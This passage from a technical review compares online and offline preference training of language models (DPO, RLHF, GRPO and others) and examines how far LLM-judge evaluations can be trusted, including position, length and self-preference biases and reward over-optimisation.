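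First-choice votes show which method won but hardly separate the others, because when one summary is usually the best of four, a close second and a distant fourth both get few votes. The average scores are more informative. Online DPO scored 3.95, offline DPO 3.46 and RLHF 3.38, so offline DPO and RLHF were close together, about half a point behind online DPO.

Guo and colleagues also compared the online and offline versions of each direct alignment method in pairs, with human raters:

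| Task and loss | Online wins | Tie | Offline wins | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

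The online version won in every row. The margin was smallest on helpfulness, where raters preferred offline DPO in a fifth of cases. On TL;DR, the choice of loss mattered much less online than offline. The three online scores lie within 0.11 of each other, while the offline scores range from 2.93 for IPO to 3.46 for DPO. Online DPO's summaries were also noticeably longer, which raters may have rewarded, but online DPO still scored highest among summaries of similar length.

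Guo and colleagues tracked each policy's win rate over the SFT baseline during training, with Google's Gemini Pro as the judge. Offline DPO's win rate rose quickly at first, then fell sharply after about 3,500 steps. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps. The researchers attribute the fall to overfitting, which is plausible given the size of the dataset. At 128 pairs per step, 3,500 steps use 448,000 pairs. If the training set held the 92,000 comparisons that Lee and colleagues count, the policy had trained on each one almost five times by then. Online DPO may also reuse posts, but it gets a new pair of summaries each time.

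This collapse does not explain the human results, because offline DPO lost even with the benefit of early stopping. For the paired comparisons, Guo and colleagues chose the best online and offline DPO models they had, using win rates judged by Gemini Pro and their own reading of the outputs.

### A smaller annotator

PaLM 2 L is a far more capable model than the policy it was teaching. To see how much that mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO on TL;DR with two smaller annotators, PaLM 2 S and PaLM 2 XS. Gemini Pro judged the results. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each opponent:

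| Annotator | Against SFT baseline | Against offline DPO | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 82.31% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

With an annotator the size of the policy, online DPO clearly improved on the SFT baseline, but it only matched RLHF and lost to offline DPO almost two times in three. With the mid-sized annotator, it was still slightly behind offline DPO. It had a large lead only with PaLM 2 L. The policy sampled fresh responses in all three runs, so fresh sampling alone was not enough to beat offline training on human labels.

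At the bottom of this range, the human raters saw a smaller difference than Gemini Pro, whose 35.8% suggests that online DPO with the XS annotator clearly lost. The human raters gave it an average score of 3.41, against 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF.

Weak annotators are less accurate, which probably accounts for much of the pattern. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 78.0% of comparisons, PaLM 2 S on 73.8% and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. PaLM 2 XS also favoured the same position 56% of the time, regardless of which summary was there. Averaging over both orders removes some of this bias, but it doesn't help when the model can't tell which summary is better.

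In Lee and colleagues' version of the test, however, a weak labeller did little harm. RLAIF beat the SFT baseline 68% of the time with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller and 71% of the time with PaLM 2 L, and the difference was not significant. This may be because a reward model learns from tens of thousands of labels before the policy trains on its scores, so random errors can partly cancel out, whereas online DPO updates the policy on each label directly. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies used different judges and algorithms.

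The task also matters. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 S for helpfulness with PaLM 2 XS, a smaller and weaker model, as the annotator. Online DPO still won 59.44% of comparisons with offline DPO, and 89.26% when PaLM 2 L was the annotator. They suggest that a weaker annotator can work because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one.

### Sampling and labelling changed together

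Guo and colleagues present their results as evidence for online feedback over offline feedback, but their two forms of DPO also differed in the source and number of their labels. People labelled the pairs for offline DPO, while PaLM 2 L labelled many more for online DPO. By step 4,000, PaLM 2 L had labelled 512,000 pairs, over five times as many as the human comparisons Lee and colleagues counted.

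On harmlessness, the instructions also differed. The stored human labels marked which response was less harmful, whereas Guo and colleagues told the annotator to look for a response that was both helpful and harmless, with priority on harmlessness. Some of online DPO's advantage on this task could come from instructions that better described what raters wanted.

Two further runs would help separate the effect of the labeller from that of sampling fresh summaries. The first is offline DPO on the stored summaries, using PaLM 2 L's labels instead of human labels. If it did nearly as well as online DPO, most of the gain would come from the labeller. The second is online DPO with people judging the fresh summaries, which would show the effect of sampling with the labeller held constant, though Guo and colleagues regarded human feedback during training as prohibitively expensive.

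Lee and colleagues' experiment is a partial substitute for these runs. Policies trained with PaLM 2 L's labels were as good as those trained with human labels, which suggests that PaLM 2 L's labels are not simply better than people's. But the policy learned from those labels only through a reward model the size of PaLM 2 XS, which may have lost some of the distinctions PaLM 2 L could make. A policy that learns from PaLM 2 L directly might gain more.

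The four-way comparison also fits poorly with the claim that online training is what matters. RLHF and RLAIF both learn from the current policy's responses, as online DPO does, yet raters chose them no more often than offline DPO. RLAIF took its preferences from the same model as online DPO, but it used a small fixed reward model. Guo and colleagues overlook this difference when they conclude that the AI feedback was of equal quality in the two methods and only the learning procedure differed. In their own further run, online DPO with that reward model lost to online DPO with the live annotator, which indicates that the source of the judgement mattered too.

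The safest reading is that fresh samples, a strong live annotator and the DPO loss together worked much better than the alternatives on a small model. The annotator-size test shows that this combination needs the strong annotator, but not how much the fresh samples contribute.

### Newer models

Guo and colleagues noted that their main results were all for a PaLM 2 XS policy, and that larger models write better responses, which an annotator may find harder to tell apart. Google has since replaced PaLM 2 with several generations of newer models. In tests with newer models in 2025 and 2026, online DPO has still outperformed offline DPO, but reinforcement learning has often matched or beaten online DPO.

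The broadest of these tests is by He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. They trained Qwen2-7B, an open-weight model, with feedback from the roughly ten times larger Qwen2-72B-Instruct. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each policy's responses to 1,000 prompts with those of the SFT baseline. The win rates are averages over three training runs, each at its best checkpoint:

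| Method | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.17% | 81.34% | 77.91% |
| Offline SimPO | 64.57% | 86.45% | 68.27% |
| Online DPO | 78.47% | 88.86% | 83.55% |
| Online IPO | 76.33% | 88.17% | 84.89% |
| Online SLiC | 78.29% | 91.49% | 83.99% |
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% |
| RLOO | 77.59% | 87.98% | 85.00% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% |
| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% |

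SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. RLOO, like GRPO, uses the scores of other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. DAR, which the researchers developed, fine-tunes the policy on its own responses and gives more weight to those that the annotator rates highly.

Online DPO beat offline DPO on all three tasks, by 11 points on TL;DR. The two were not compared directly, but if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, their win rates over a shared baseline would imply that online DPO wins about 64% of the time. That is a clear advantage, though well short of online DPO's 82% win rate in Guo and colleagues' test, with Gemini Pro as the judge. The three online losses gave similar results on TL;DR, as they did in that test.

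The order among the online methods is less settled. GRPO was ahead of online DPO on TL;DR and harmlessness but behind it on helpfulness. Its lead on TL;DR is more impressive because it trained for only one pass over the posts, while online DPO trained for five. But GRPO may have had better feedback. The annotator rated each summary from 1 to 10 for the reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO, and chose between two summaries for online DPO. Its ratings agreed with people's preferences on 74.97% of TL;DR comparisons, while its direct choices agreed on 71.35%.

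The PPO row is a form of direct-RLAIF because the ratings went straight to the policy, whereas Guo and colleagues' RLHF used a fixed reward model fitted to human labels. The differences in algorithm, labellers and reward signal complicate any combined ranking of "PPO" in the 2026 study and "RLHF" in the 2024 study.

In He and colleagues' results, the online method PPO did worse than both offline methods on helpfulness, although they write that all the online methods outperformed the offline ones. PPO's low ranking may reflect their set-up, because they found it sensitive to its settings and gave it a value function based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the policy.

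*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported a PPO win rate of 65.87% on TL;DR, slightly below offline DPO's 67.17%. A year later, PPO's win rate was seven points higher and offline DPO's had not changed, which put PPO comfortably ahead. The earlier version also has the same mixture of causes as Guo and colleagues' experiment, because offline DPO learned from human preferences and online DPO from an AI model's. The 11-point gap therefore repeats their result on newer models but does not test what caused it.

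He and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning runs with the newer Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Qwen3-32B as the annotator and GPT-5.1 as the judge. On TL;DR, PPO won 60.70% of comparisons with the SFT baseline, GRPO 68.27% and RLOO 68.80%. GRPO no longer led RLOO, and PPO was still last. The repeat included neither form of DPO, so it adds no evidence on how online and offline methods compare.

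*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that comparison. The researchers trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR data and used the same human comparisons for offline and online DPO. For the online version, a reward model fitted to those comparisons ranked new samples from the policy. GPT-4o preferred the online version's summaries, even though the researchers had tuned offline DPO until it scored well above earlier published results. The online method was only loosely online, because the policy generated all its samples in one batch before the update. The study did not include PPO.

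Recent human ratings are scarcer. In *HAEPO* (2025), people rated TL;DR summaries from two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GRPO averaged 3.9 with Llama and 4.0 with Qwen, compared with 3.5 and 3.7 for DPO. Both differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The result has little bearing on RLHF because GRPO's reward measured features such as similarity in meaning and closeness in length, and did not come from a model of human preferences.

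## How far can the evaluations be trusted?

Nearly all the results so far are win rates, which depend on the researchers' choice of prompts, baseline, judge and method of counting verdicts. Each of these choices can change the win rate, and a few can favour online training in particular. Guo and colleagues' evaluation is a useful example because they ran several checks on it.

### Prompts, baselines and checkpoints

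Guo and colleagues took their test prompts from the same datasets as their training prompts, and acknowledge that they did not test on unfamiliar ones. Harder prompts can also widen the gap between models. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found that stronger models had a larger lead over weaker ones on prompts that demanded more specific knowledge and problem-solving.

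A win rate over the SFT baseline depends on how good the baseline was. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* points out that developers often fine-tune on responses from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, then take feedback from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. The paper attributes almost all of the gain from preference training in these pipelines to this mismatch. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses, without preference training, did better than the full pipelines. A weak baseline also makes good systems look alike. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a system that beats the baseline 98% of the time would win 72% of direct comparisons with one that beats it 95% of the time.

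Researchers must also decide which checkpoint, or saved stage of training, to compare. Guo and colleagues picked the best model of each kind, which was fairer to offline DPO than comparing the final models. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. If 12 checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 5 points better than it is, on average. This problem largely doesn't affect Guo and colleagues' human results, which come from new ratings of the chosen models.

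The online and offline policies had the same starting model, loss, batch size and learning rate, but different labels. They were also not compared at equal KL divergence from the reference model, so online DPO may have done better partly by moving further from it. Training costs were not matched either. A developer with a fixed budget could spend the money for online sampling and annotation on labelling more stored pairs instead, and the experiment doesn't show which would work better.

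### Ties and sample size

Guo and colleagues don't report how many comparisons their human raters made, but the TL;DR percentages for online against offline DPO match 58 wins, 7 losses and 26 ties out of 91 comparisons. This total is an inference, and multiples such as 182 would fit equally well. The percentages for IPO, SLiC and harmlessness similarly match totals of 54, 63 and 78, allowing for rounding, so the samples were probably small.

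The same 91 verdicts give Online DPO a win rate of 64% if ties count as losses, 78% if each tie counts as half a win, and 89% if ties are excluded. Win rates from two studies may therefore not be comparable if the studies treat ties differently.

Excluding ties, online DPO won 58 of 65 comparisons, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 95%. That sample is large enough to show that raters preferred online DPO, but it would be too small to settle a close contest. A 55% win rate from 65 comparisons has an interval of roughly 43% to 67%, and narrowing that to 5 points either way would take nearly 400 comparisons, again excluding ties.

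The interval accounts only for random variation in which posts the raters saw. The raters saw one chosen model per method, and another training run with a different random seed would produce a different policy. He et al. handle this better by averaging over three runs, though they relied on an AI judge.

### What 70% agreement means

Most studies use a language model as the judge because human ratings are slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues tested theirs on pairs that people had already compared:

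| Model | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro (judge) | 69.33% | 72.04% | 69.27% |
| PaLM 2 L (annotator) | 73.23% | 69.11% | 69.83% |

Raw agreement with people makes judges look better than they are, because a coin toss would agree half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than agreement corrected for chance. On summaries, Gemini Pro's 69% agreement becomes about 39% on a scale where guessing scores zero. The study also found that judges moved by as many as 14 places in the rankings from one benchmark to another, so a judge's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

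The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with one another on only about 73% of summary comparisons. If their errors were independent, each researcher was right about 84% of the time, and a judge that agreed with one of them 69% of the time would be right about 78% of the time. Gemini Pro may therefore be a better judge than the table suggests.

Guo and colleagues averaged Gemini Pro's verdicts over both orders of each pair of responses, as they did with the annotator's. This offsets position bias, which is among the most studied flaws of AI judges, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). A judge that always picked the first response would score every pair at 50% after averaging.

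### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose people would prefer online DPO's summary in 80% of pairs, and the judge gets 30% of verdicts wrong regardless of which summary is better. It correctly records a win in 70% of the pairs that online DPO deserves to win, and wrongly records one in 30% of the rest. The reported win rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

A true win rate of 80% therefore appears as 62%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse this calculation with a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. Let $w$ be the true win rate and $p$ the reported one. Let $q_1$ be the judge's accuracy on pairs that the system should win, and $q_0$ its accuracy on pairs that it should lose. Then

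$$p = w\,q_1 + (1-w)(1-q_0), \qquad w = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With both accuracies at 0.7, a reported 62% becomes $0.32/0.4 = 80\%$ again. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any sampling error in $p$ by 2.5. The accuracies have to be estimated from a sample that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a case, with $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, in which narrowing the interval to 10 points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

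If the judge is equally accurate whichever method gave the better response, its errors pull the win rate towards 50% and make online DPO's lead look smaller than it is. With a judge that is 70% accurate, the measured win rate could never exceed 70%. Yet with Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons. Correcting this figure with Gemini Pro's measured agreement of 69% gives an impossible 133%, and even the higher accuracy figure of 78% gives 107%.

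Gemini Pro's errors as the judge in this comparison must therefore have followed some other pattern. The new summaries may have differed from each other more clearly than the stored pairs did, which would make them easier to judge. A more worrying possibility is that its errors mostly favoured online DPO.

### Errors shared with the annotator

Online DPO trains a policy to produce whatever its annotator prefers, including anything the annotator overrates. If the annotator overrates confident, detailed summaries, the policy will write more of them, and a judge with the same bias will make most of its mistakes in the policy's favour.

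Suppose people like online and offline DPO equally, and the judge recognises 90% of online DPO's deserved wins but only half of offline DPO's. The judge is still wrong 30% of the time overall, but it now reports a win rate of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ for online DPO. A researcher who assumed 70% accuracy on both kinds of pair would adjust this to 100%. The formula gives the correct win rate of 50% only if the researcher measures the two rates, $q_1$ and $q_0$, on responses from the systems being compared.

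Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data. Two AI judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen in the judges' raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened the apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, because the judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. A correction that used human labels for each model restored the right order but overstated Gemma's lead.

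Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro as the judge partly to reduce this risk, since PaLM 2 L had been the annotator. But both are Google models, and on summaries they were given the same prompt, including its definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage. Online DPO had therefore in effect trained on the judge's instructions, while offline DPO had learned from people's choices. Results were similar with PaLM 2 L as the judge, but this adds little because that model had supplied the training labels.

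The human ratings are much stronger evidence. People also clearly preferred online DPO, so errors shared by the two models cannot explain its whole lead. Most of the comparisons between annotators of different sizes use only Gemini Pro's ratings, so they deserve less confidence.

### Do judges favour related models?

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models trained on data from related models. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and compared the two copies using different judges. Their leakage score measures by what percentage a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that copy. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that the related judge gives the copy a win rate of about 62%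 and the other judge gives it about 38%.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students imitated text from the related model. An annotator in online DPO only chooses between responses, so a further test by Li, Sun and colleagues is more relevant. When they trained students with DPO and used the related model only to label preferences, the score fell to 5.2%, or about 53% against 47%. An effect of that size could decide a close contest but could not produce the leads Guo and colleagues report. The study did not test online DPO, where the effect may be larger because the policy keeps generating new responses and learning from the annotator's choices.

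Much of the bias seems to come from style. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style roughly halved the score for the GPT and Gemini pair, from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether its student wrote a response would not detect the bias.

Studies are less consistent on whether judges favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that 8 of 20 models favoured themselves, 9 were biased against themselves and 3 were close to neutral. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while Qwen marked its family down by 2.8. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on tasks with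 images, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge of medical answers. The medical study compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer, so that a judge wasn't counted as biased for ranking its own good answer highly. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%.

These differences mean researchers have to measure the bias of each judge they use. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Li, Chiang and colleagues reduced self-preference by combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with human labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives one reason: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and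 models from one provider often share mistakes.

### Length

Both people and AI judges often prefer longer responses, and this preference could have helped online DPO. To compare summaries of similar length, Guo and colleagues sorted each method's summaries into six groups by length and plotted the average human score of each group. Online DPO still led, so its advantage did not come simply from writing more.

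The check does not rule out other explanations. The groups may contain different posts, because a policy's long summaries tend to come from posts with more to summarise. With perhaps 91 posts and six groups, some groups must be small. Summaries of equal length can also differ in tone or apparent detail, which raters may reward regardless of accuracy. Because the plot uses human scores, it does not show how much length influenced Gemini Pro.

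A test on helpfulness adds some reassurance. When Guo and colleagues told the annotator to prefer shorter responses when quality was similar, average response length fell from about 120 tokens to 90, and the human rating fell from 4.08 to 3.72. That was still above offline DPO's 3.44, although they do not report the length of offline DPO's responses.

AlpacaEval, a common test of general instruction-following, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The win rate is the average probability GPT-4 Turbo assigns to the model's response being the better one, and AlpacaEval adjusts it statistically for response length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the unadjusted win rate was easy to exploit. One model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed.

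Their solution is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b \tanh(d/s) + c\,g_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general quality, $d$ is how much longer its response is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $g_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $d$ set to zero. Suppose that for one instruction the quality and difficulty terms add to 0.4, $b$ is 0.6, and the response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted chance of winning is 70%, or 60% without the length term.

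With this adjustment, the same changes in prompting moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjustment did not fully remove the effect of length, since changing the requested length in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%. The regression also removes the effect of length where a longer answer is better because it contains more of what the user needs.

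### What Arena-Hard measures

Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues introduced, tests mostly technical problem-solving. They started with 200,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4 Turbo score them on seven qualities, such as complexity and domain knowledge. They then took two questions from each of 250 high-scoring topics. For each of the 500 prompts, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the model's response with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and a strong preference counts for more than a slight one.

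Arena-Hard-Auto's original prompts are in English and have no follow-up turns, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model summarises Reddit posts. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. An optional style control adjusts scores for length, headings, bold text and lists. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

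Both benchmarks agree closely with human rankings of widely differing chatbots. This does not guarantee that they can rank two versions of one model that differ only in training method. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives Arena-Hard scores from two judges for the same trained models:

| Judge | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
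| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO with both judges, by 22 points with one and 12 with the other. But online DPO scored higher than GRPO when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and lower when GPT-4o was. The 95% confidence intervals for online DPO and GRPO don't overlap under either judge, so each result would look conclusive on its own. The intervals account for sampling error but not for the choice of judge.

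Tang and colleagues avoid the judge's errors by simulating the whole problem, using one "golden" preference model in place of people for both labelling and evaluation. Most studies cannot do this because they are about what real people prefer.

### A checklist for online–offline comparisons

1. **Labels.** Did the same person or model label the data for both methods, and did each method get the same number of labels?
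2. **Training budget.** Did the researchers compare the policies at equal computation or equal KL divergence, or only after the same number of steps?
3. **Checkpoints.** Could the offline method stop at its best point, and did fresh verdicts produce the final figures?
4. **Judge.** Does the judge share a model family or a prompt with the annotator? If so, the win rate may overstate the online method's lead.
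5. **Human check.** Did people label a sample of responses from both systems, so that readers can see whether the judge makes more mistakes on one of them?
6. **Order and ties.** Did the judge see both orders, and how did the researchers count ties?
7. **Length.** How long were each system's responses, and does the lead survive an adjustment for length?
8. **Sample.** How many prompts and training runs does the result rest on, and is the lead larger than the uncertainty from both?

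## Does the gap remain when the data and the loss are the same?

Guo and colleagues' online and offline policies learned from different labels, so their results cannot isolate the effect of fresh sampling. Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the same labels, loss and starting model for both kinds of training. Online training still did better on all four datasets. They tested five possible explanations, and none accounted for the whole gap.

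### One model in place of the human judges

The datasets were the TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons of chatbot answers from Chat Arena. For each one, the experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels.
2. The golden model relabelled every pair. From then on its choices counted as the truth, and the human labels played no further part.
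3. For offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned from the relabelled pairs.
4. For online training, a "proxy" preference model of the same size learned from the relabelled pairs, then judged new pairs that the policy wrote as it trained.
5. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The opponent had trained online with the golden model itself as its judge, an advantage that neither method under test had.

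The researchers trained both policies with the IPO loss. The proxy took the two responses as input together, like Zhao and colleagues' ranking model. When the researchers gave it the responses in only one order, the policy easily exploited the proxy's remaining position bias, so they used both orders.

Some of the experiment's design helped offline training. The researchers used one group of settings for the online runs but tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths offline. The offline runs lasted up to 20,000 steps, compared with 4,000 online. The researchers also fine-tuned the SFT baseline on both responses from every pair, so the stored pairs were much like the policy's own outputs at the start of training.

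### Quality rises and then falls

On every dataset, the win rate rose as the policy drifted from the SFT baseline and later fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had devised the golden-model design to measure this over-optimisation without buying huge numbers of human labels. In their reinforcement learning runs, the golden score followed a simple curve:

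$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The constant $a$ sets the early gains, and $b$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces them. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the golden score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and returns to its starting value of zero when the divergence is about 55. Over the same range, the proxy's score mostly keeps rising.

The two scores diverge because the proxy is reliable only on responses like those it was trained on. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping, and the policy will keep adding them. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, while a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*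 (2026) also treats the location of the peak as dependent on the number of comparisons. Tang and colleagues' peaks are therefore specific to their datasets and proxy size.

Offline training has no proxy model, but a policy can still overfit the stored pairs, which are only a sample of the golden model's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4 win rates and found that the same formula describes offline methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

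At the same KL divergence, Tang and colleagues' online policies generally had higher win rates than their offline ones. The online policies also had a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with larger gaps on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chat Arena.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods. In their tests, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to quality. Tang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they held the loss fixed, but online and offline training may still drift differently. The difference in peaks is safer evidence because it doesn't depend on how either method uses KL divergence.

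### No new information

In most reinforcement learning, we would expect online training to have an advantage, because a program that plays a game learns the true score of each new move, while a program that studies old games cannot. Tang and colleagues' online policy did not have access to true scores. Its new responses were scored by a proxy trained on the same pairs as the offline policy, so those scores were extrapolated from the same pairs.

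Swamy and colleagues frame the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, which implies that processing data cannot add information about its source. Fitting a reward model to the pairs can lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy cannot restore it. In principle, a trainer could calculate the best policy for a given reward model without drawing any samples.

Yet in their own TL;DR experiment, online DPO beat offline DPO across three random seeds, with the same SFT baseline, settings and number of updates. It also did better when the researchers scored the policies on the training objective, so the gap can't be explained by policies exploiting GPT-4o's preferences as a judge. Adding a round of online training to a finished offline policy helped more than a second pass over the stored pairs, even though it used no new human labels.

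The gap is therefore not peculiar to one loss or one laboratory's golden model.

### The same responses in a different order

Online training produces far more varied responses than a stored dataset contains, because the policy keeps changing. Tang and colleagues tested whether this wider coverage explains the gap. They saved all the response pairs that an online run produced, about 128,000 with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them offline.

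The new policy reproduced the online run almost exactly when it was trained on the pairs in their original order. This is expected mathematically, since both policies start from the same parameters and receive the same batches. However, losing one or two batches was enough to make the learning curves diverge drastically.

They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. It used the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but its first update might include a pair that the online policy had generated near the end of training. On most datasets, the result was little better than ordinary offline training. The shuffled and online runs had identical coverage and identical proxy labels, so neither can explain the difference between them. Swamy and colleagues note a proof that offline methods need better coverage than online ones, so coverage may still matter elsewhere.

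The test is based on an experiment with game-playing programs in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Two identical learners received the same stream of data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other, passive learner generally failed to learn the task. Across 57 Atari games, the two learners ended up ranking different actions as best in more than 75% of situations on average.

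Chat Arena was an exception, because training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training. Having the right responses therefore mattered more there than having them in the right order. Mild shuffling did not reduce performance, since slightly old responses still resemble what the policy would write now. Performance dropped only when the order was thoroughly mixed.

Even where shuffled data works, it isn't a practical substitute for online training, because someone has to complete an online run to obtain it.

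### Better responses did not help

Shuffling moves some of the online run's early, weaker responses to late in training, which might hold the policy back. More generally, offline methods might perform worse because their stored responses are poor. Tang and colleagues therefore built new offline datasets with better responses. They took the prompts from the original data, had policies from different stages of an online run write the responses, and used the golden model to label the pairs.

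| Who wrote the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| The stored pairs, similar to two samples from the SFT baseline | Among the best |
| SFT baseline and the online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 steps and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Barely better than the SFT baseline |

Training on the best responses gave some of the worst results, even though the golden model labelled them directly. Greater contrast within a pair did not reliably help either, even when the two responses came from steps 800 and 4,000 and differed a good deal in quality. Good results required at least one response in each pair to come from the SFT baseline, where the new policy also started. Which of the top two rows did better depended on the dataset.

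Tang and colleagues regard the bottom row as a failure of existing theory. If the dataset covers every possible response, the best policy under the offline IPO objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats one of its responses. They interpret this as an improvement on $\mu$, which the trained policy came nowhere near. The formula promises less than that. The penalty still pulls the policy towards the SFT baseline, so the optimum is sure to do at least as well against $\mu$ as the baseline does, but it may not beat $\mu$ itself. The tiny gain is still telling. Their conjecture is that a strong policy writes too narrow a range of responses for the theory's assumption to hold, and the policy being trained hardly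 ever writes anything similar.

### Good classifiers, worse writers

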